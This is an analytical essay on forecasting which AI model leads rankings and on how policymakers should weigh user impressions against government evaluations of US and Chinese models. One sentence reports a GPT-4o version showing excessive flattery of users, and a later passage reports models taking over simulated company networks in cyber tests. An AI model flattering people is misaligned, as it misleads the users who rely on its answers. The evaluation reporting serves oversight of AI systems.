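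People can also make the same mistake without copying one another. The blogger thezvi, in a post also called *GPT-5*, argues that the release was so botched that people underrated the model. A faulty launch can spoil the first impressions of thousands of people who tried the model separately, so their reports all share a cause.

### From a question to a forecast

A forecaster should first state the question precisely enough for a stranger to settle it. For example, "On March 31, 2027, will an Anthropic model that anyone can buy have the highest published score on the Remote Labor Index?" is much better than "Will Anthropic lead in March?" because it specifies the date, the kind of work and the models that count. It still needs a rule for ties and later corrections. The prediction markets' questions are useful examples, since traders have a financial reason to find every ambiguity.

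The forecaster next needs a starting probability. DeFi Rate's list of winners in Polymarket's monthly market includes 14 months for which the previous month is also listed, and the previous month's winner won again in 12 of them. A forecaster who knew nothing else could therefore start with about an 86% chance that the last winner will win again. That figure applies only to the text ranking. For the Remote Labor Index, the forecaster would have to count how often that index's leader has changed.

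Forecasters can then adjust that number using impressions from tasks similar to those in the question. For a question about freelance projects, these include Arena's coding and agent sessions and reports from programmers who use several companies' agents on similar work. Arena's text ranking is nearly useless for this question, since its voters put Fable 5.2 level with Opus 4.6.

Past agreement between two measures gives a rough likelihood ratio. If votes pick the better model in a fraction a of pairs, the ratio is a / (1 − a). For the 11 highest-scoring models, the correlation of 0.70 between Arena's text ranking and the Epoch Capabilities Index implies agreement on about 75% of pairs and a ratio of 3. For the closely matched models in the middle, the correlation of 0.16 implies agreement on about 55% and a ratio of 1.2. Rival companies' best models are often closely matched, so a ratio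 of 2 for a text-vote lead is probably generous.

Votes also need time to accumulate. When Gemini 4 Carbon entered the text ranking in mid-November, it was four points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, which IT之家 treated as a tie for first place. A week later, the gap was seven points. Carbon's margin was ±10 on about 4,300 votes, so the site would need about 17,000 votes for each model to establish a seven-point gap at the usual 95% standard. A forecaster can still use the gap before then. If both models have margins of ±10, there is roughly an 83% chance that the leader would stay ahead with unlimited votes, though the votes so far may establish little besides the models' order.

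Forecasters should sort signals by where they came from before combining them. In late November, the text ranking, Polymarket's 97% and news stories about either one all depended heavily on the same few thousand votes for Google's new models, so they should count as one signal. Market prices may also depend on forum opinion. *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) describes enthusiasts looking for clues on social media and ranking sites before they bet. When two signals share a cause, the safest simple rule is to use the stronger one and ignore the other.

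Finally, the forecaster should write down the probability, the date and the reasons, so they can score the forecast later. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Google won in October, after Polymarket had given it an 8% chance on September 27 (Humphries, 2026, *Best AI Model Odds*). That forecast scores (0.08 − 1)², or 0.85, while the 70% forecast of October 13 scores 0.09. The 8% forecast was not necessarily foolish, because events with an 8% chance should happen about one time in twelve. Only a long series of forecasts can show whether a forecaster is overconfident.

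To be useful, a series of forecasts needs a simple baseline for comparison. Someone who gave the previous month's winner an 86% chance every month would have averaged a score of 0.12 over those 14 months. That slightly overstates how well the method works, because the 86% comes from the same months. Still, a forecaster who spends hours reading forums and can't beat 0.12 has no evidence that the reading helps.

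### The first days after a release

A quick impression is most useful when a forecaster can't wait for independent tests. Some tests are available at release, as METR's assessment of GPT-5 was, so it is worth checking for them. Otherwise, the alternatives are usually the developer's own benchmark table and an early Arena score that private testing may have raised. Users can try tasks missing from the developer's published results, as SemiAnalysis's engineers did successfully with GPT-5.5.

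Such an impression should still move a forecast only a little. A likelihood ratio of 1.3 would raise a probability from 33% to 39%. If a good independent test a week later has a ratio of 4, the test alone would raise the original 33% to 67%, and the test and the impression together would raise it to 72%. The early impression then hardly matters, and the forecaster can drop it altogether if the early users and the testers ran the model in the same faulty software.

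Early praise and early criticism also deserve different weights. Suppose a reviewer with early access praises 95% of models that turn out to lead and 85% of those that don't. Their praise raises a 33% forecast that a model will lead to only 36%. Their criticism is three times as likely if the model doesn't lead, so it lowers the same 33% forecast to 14%. For a critic who dislikes nearly every release, praise is much stronger evidence than a complaint.

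## How should policymakers weigh impressions?

A government that signs a contract or changes its export rules based on a misread ranking may face the consequences for years, while a forecaster can correct the same mistake a week later. The gap between American and Chinese models is a good test of which evidence policymakers can use, because impressions of it spread quickly and government evaluators have also measured it.

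On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited the model's high Arena rankings and suggested that the six-to-twelve-month lead American officials had relied on might have collapsed. Those rankings were real, but so were the results from British and American government testers, who reported within a week that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the leading models at cyberattacks.

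### A percentage with no meaning

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, says that the performance gap between US and Chinese models "has effectively closed". It cites Arena's text ranking as evidence. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. Stanford HAI divides the 39-point difference by the Chinese model's score to get a US lead of 2.7%.

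That percentage is meaningless because the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary. Adding or subtracting 1,000 points to or from every score would greatly change the percentage but leave every prediction the same.

| Change to every score | US and Chinese scores | "Percentage lead" | Predicted US win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1,000 | 503 and 464 | 8.4% | 56% |
| None | 1,503 and 1,464 | 2.7% | 56% |
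| Add 1,000 | 2,503 and 2,464 | 1.6% | 56% |

In the week to November 22, the top US text model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 1,527 points and the top Chinese one, Kimi K3, scored 1,488, again a gap of 39 points. The US lead would have shrunk to 2.6% by Stanford HAI's method, but only because both scores were higher. Gemini's predicted win rate was still about 56%, or between 54% and 57% allowing for margins of error.

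A policymaker can fairly conclude that people who chat with the best Chinese model like it nearly as much as the best American one. Stanford HAI's finding that the gap has "effectively closed" is a much stronger claim. In the same chapter, Stanford HAI warns that a model's place on Arena "may partly reflect adaptation to the platform rather than general capability", but it doesn't apply that warning to its finding about China.

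The same votes can also support the opposite headline, that Chinese models were about nine months behind. In late November, Kimi K3 was still 15 points below Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had launched in February. Such a small difference in votes can mean a lag of many months because the top score in the text ranking rose by only 24 points between March and November.

Arena's other rankings show wider gaps. In July, Kimi K3 led the front-end ranking with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Claude Fable 5, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). By late November, the best Chinese model in that ranking, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max, was ninth, 73 points behind the leader. At that gap, the leader would win about 60% of votes between the two. In IT之家's table for agents, Qwen4 Max had a net improvement of 7.3%, compared with 27.4% for Claude Fable 5.2.

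Other widely reported percentages use different scales. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) repeats a Bloomberg Intelligence figure for June, which seems to come from LiveBench benchmark scores. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. A benchmark score does have a real zero, since a model can get every question wrong, but the percentage gap depends on how hard the questions are, and choosing easy ones can make it small. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 1% lower than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a mathematics test and 47% lower on a programming test.

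### What government evaluators found

Both of those scores come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. CAISI estimates capability much as Epoch AI does for its index, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. Its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored that model at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260 (CAISI, 2026), which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

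CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own published results, the model matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of the nine used questions that were not public. On one of those two, a programming test called PortBench, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

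CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) also covers Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91% | 96% | 93% |
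| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing public code | 75% | 81% | 90% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 42% | 78% | 80% |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on a browser engine | 21% | 41% | 57% |

Models score so close to the maximum on the first two tests that the results barely distinguish them. The gaps are larger on long technical work, which few people try in a chat window. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released in December 2025, and similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

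The latest official results for a Chinese model are narrower. UK AISI (the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body) and CAISI tested only hacking in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the best US models averaged 76%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 did not run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, in any of 41 tasks, while the best US models did so in 20 on average.

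The two institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading US models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it was able to break into a small, badly defended network by itself. A government worried about cyberattacks may care more about that success than about Kimi K3's lower average.

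CAISI is an American agency judging foreign competitors, which is a reason to check its findings against others. UK AISI, working separately, also found a lag, but a shorter one. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes UK AISI's estimate that leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

### Why the estimates differ

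Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) made two estimates of this gap for Kimi K3 alone, one from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and one from the analyst's own calculation using Epoch's method.

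| Chinese model | Basis of the estimate | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice of tests | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests, all subjects | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests, cyber only | about 4 |
| Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index | about 1.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch's method | about 5 |

Most of the spread comes from the choice of tests. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, of which 24 tested vision or agentic tasks and none tested cyber skills. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35. Yet early results on FrontierMath put it behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. The Intelligence Index in July also leaned towards agentic and short programming tasks, so it scored Kimi K3 higher than a broader set of tests would.

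These figures all measure how long ago American developers had a model as good as a given Chinese one. A government planning ahead may want to know when Chinese developers will match today's best American model. That is harder to estimate, and the gap can be longer. On scaling01's trend lines, which assume that past trends continue, Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it.

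A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving, so it can shrink while the gap in capability stays the same. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap averaged eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the leaders were gaining about two points a month. Since the first reasoning models in 2024, the leaders had gained an average of 14 points a year in Epoch AI's data. At that rate, the same eight-point gap would be a lag of seven months.

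thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, makes this point in a phrase, "the months are denser now", and guesses that Kimi K3 was about six months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled a report on the same model "China has caught up in frontier AI", as Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* recounts. The evidence supports a weaker claim, which is that Chinese models had come closer in time and had matched American ones at some visible kinds of work. Officials should ask for the gap on each kind of task they care about, and treat one number for a whole country with suspicion.

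### The reaction to DeepSeek R1

A similar episode preceded the Kimi K3 headlines. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and US technology stocks temporarily lost more than $1 trillion in value. Hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before then, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026).

Stanford HAI attributes the fall in prices to fears that cheaper training methods would undermine existing business models. Investors were not judging which model was best. If they expect developers to need fewer chips, chip companies' shares can fall even if every American model is still ahead. Surprise probably made the fall steeper too, since investors react to the difference between news and what they expected.

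Voters saw R1 as nearly equal to the best American model. In February 2025 it had 1,400 points on Arena and OpenAI's o1 had 1,405, a gap so small that voters would be expected to prefer each about half the time. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scores 139.3, between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6, released in September 2024) and o1 (142.7, released in December 2024). R1 was therefore one to four months behind, which is close by the standards of Chinese models since 2023. People were right that a little-known Chinese company had come near the frontier, and only slightly wrong if they thought R1 had reached it.

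DeepSeek's release of R1 told policymakers little about the trend. R1 was about three points behind OpenAI's o1 on Epoch's index, but people who expected DeepSeek to stay that close were mistaken. In December 2025, its V3.2 was about nine points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and found that they trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by then, so the results can't show that people misjudged R1 in January, only that the comparison had gone out of date in eight months. In NIST's announcement of the findings, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates", which shows that officials can turn a technical finding into a slogan as easily as journalists can.

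Public attention did not follow capability afterwards. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scores about 145 on Epoch's index, nearly six points above R1. In its first month, people downloaded it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face only a tenth as often as they had downloaded R1, according to CAISI. An official who treated the volume of discussion as a warning would have reacted to R1, the weaker model.

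Ordinary users excited about R1's price and reasoning also missed a more worrying result, which they had no reason to look for. According to a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology, compared with a human average of 22.6%. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carries a Chinese translation. The score is a reason for specialists to investigate, though it doesn't mean that R1 could help someone make a weapon.

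### What the public cannot try

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could find flaws in their software, but withheld it from everyone else because of its hacking ability. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had been able to use the model since February 24. Public votes could not reflect what the company could already do until June, when it released Fable 5, a model of the same class.

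When Kimi K3 came third on the Intelligence Index in July, RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, pointed out that the ranking left out Mythos. By then the omission made little difference to comparisons of general capability, since scaling01 estimated Mythos at 161 on Epoch's scale and Fable 5, which was on the ranking, at 160. Overlooking Mythos had mattered much more in the spring, when users had no comparable model to try.

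Users also can't see how quickly a company's research is going, so polling them can't measure it. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

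Some models that millions of people use have dangerous abilities that most users never see. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on December 1, UK AISI reported that both OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show that they would take over a well-defended company's network. Still, the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on the test. Arena's text voters had ranked GPT-6 Astra outside their top 15.

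The institute tested the models with their safeguards switched off. Ordinary users use them with the safeguards on, have no simulated network to attack, and would usually break the law by attacking a real one. More votes won't fix this, because the relevant behaviour never appears in the conversations that people judge.

### Which evidence suits which decision

When a public agency buys an AI system for its staff, the staff's impressions are direct evidence, since a tool they avoid wastes money. The agency should collect those impressions itself, in a blind trial on its own documents, and have specialists check a sample of the answers for mistakes. It also needs to know what finished work costs. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the test, so list prices alone would not have shown which was cheaper.

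Buyers also have to look for faults that most of their testers would never notice. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking is heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A city that tried it only in English could approve it and then give its Chinese-speaking residents much worse service.

Consumer protection depends more on how many people use a product and what happens to them than on which model is best. For example, OpenAI's tests missed the excessive flattery in one version of GPT-4o, but users reported it within days. Regulators should collect complaints systematically, with the prompts and answers attached, and give priority to widely used models, even one that ranks twentieth in capability.

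Today's ranking is close to irrelevant to export controls, because officials need to know how the gap between US and Chinese models would change if Chinese companies had fewer chips. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the abilities that Chinese developers build with their own computing power, staff and data from those they derive from the United States, including through smuggled chips and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). A user who likes Kimi K3's reply can't tell which source the ability behind it came from, but the source determines whether controlling chips or cracking down on distillation would have much effect.

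Chip supplies, training costs and a series of evaluations over several years are better evidence for policymakers than user impressions. One release is a poor test of a policy because the developer may have trained the model on chips it bought before the rules changed. In July 2026 Axios reported that the US lead might be gone. In November Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls. A government that adjusted its controls after each story would have changed its policy twice in five months.

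Policymakers should give impressions almost no weight in deciding that a model is safe. Overseeing dangerous capabilities requires expert tests, access to models before release and, for risks inside a company, access to its internal records. Having test results before release matters most for open-weight models, because developers can't recall the weights and users can remove the safeguards. The joint cyber results for Kimi K3 came out on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came out 22 days after the model became available for anyone to download.

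The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release. That would be far quicker than CAISI has managed so far. Such an assessment might provide a useful first warning, but three days is too short for much more than automated tests, so officials would need to label the result as provisional.

The EU's AI Act already separates what a model can do from how many people it reaches. Annex XIII lists the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. These criteria include both benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities and the number of registered users. The Act also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

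These criteria address different dangers, because a very capable model can do serious harm with only one user, and a mediocre model can still give millions of people the same bad advice. User numbers are good evidence of reach but weak evidence of capability, as seen in the payment records of businesses and consumers. None of the criteria depends on how much users like the model, which regulators have little need to know.

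### What impressions add

Impressions are still useful to policymakers, mainly because they are available before other evidence. Kimi K3 topped Arena's front-end ranking on the day it was released. Officials who saw this could have asked for tests the same day, without drawing any conclusion about the balance of power between the two countries.

User impressions also don't depend on official access. UK AISI and CAISI could run only a selection of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and a government may lose access altogether if a developer stops cooperating. Anyone who can use a product can report on it. Official evaluators work for governments with a stake in the answer, and developers choose what to publish, so these reports give outsiders some check on both, but only for qualities that users can see.

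Finally, users find faults that nobody has written a test for. Anthropic's own evaluations did not show the server errors that Claude's users noticed in August 2025. A regulator could set a threshold in advance, such as a given number of reproducible reports of the same fault within a week, and require the developer to investigate and reply once users reach it. The regulator would use the reports to choose what to test next and the test results to decide whether to act.
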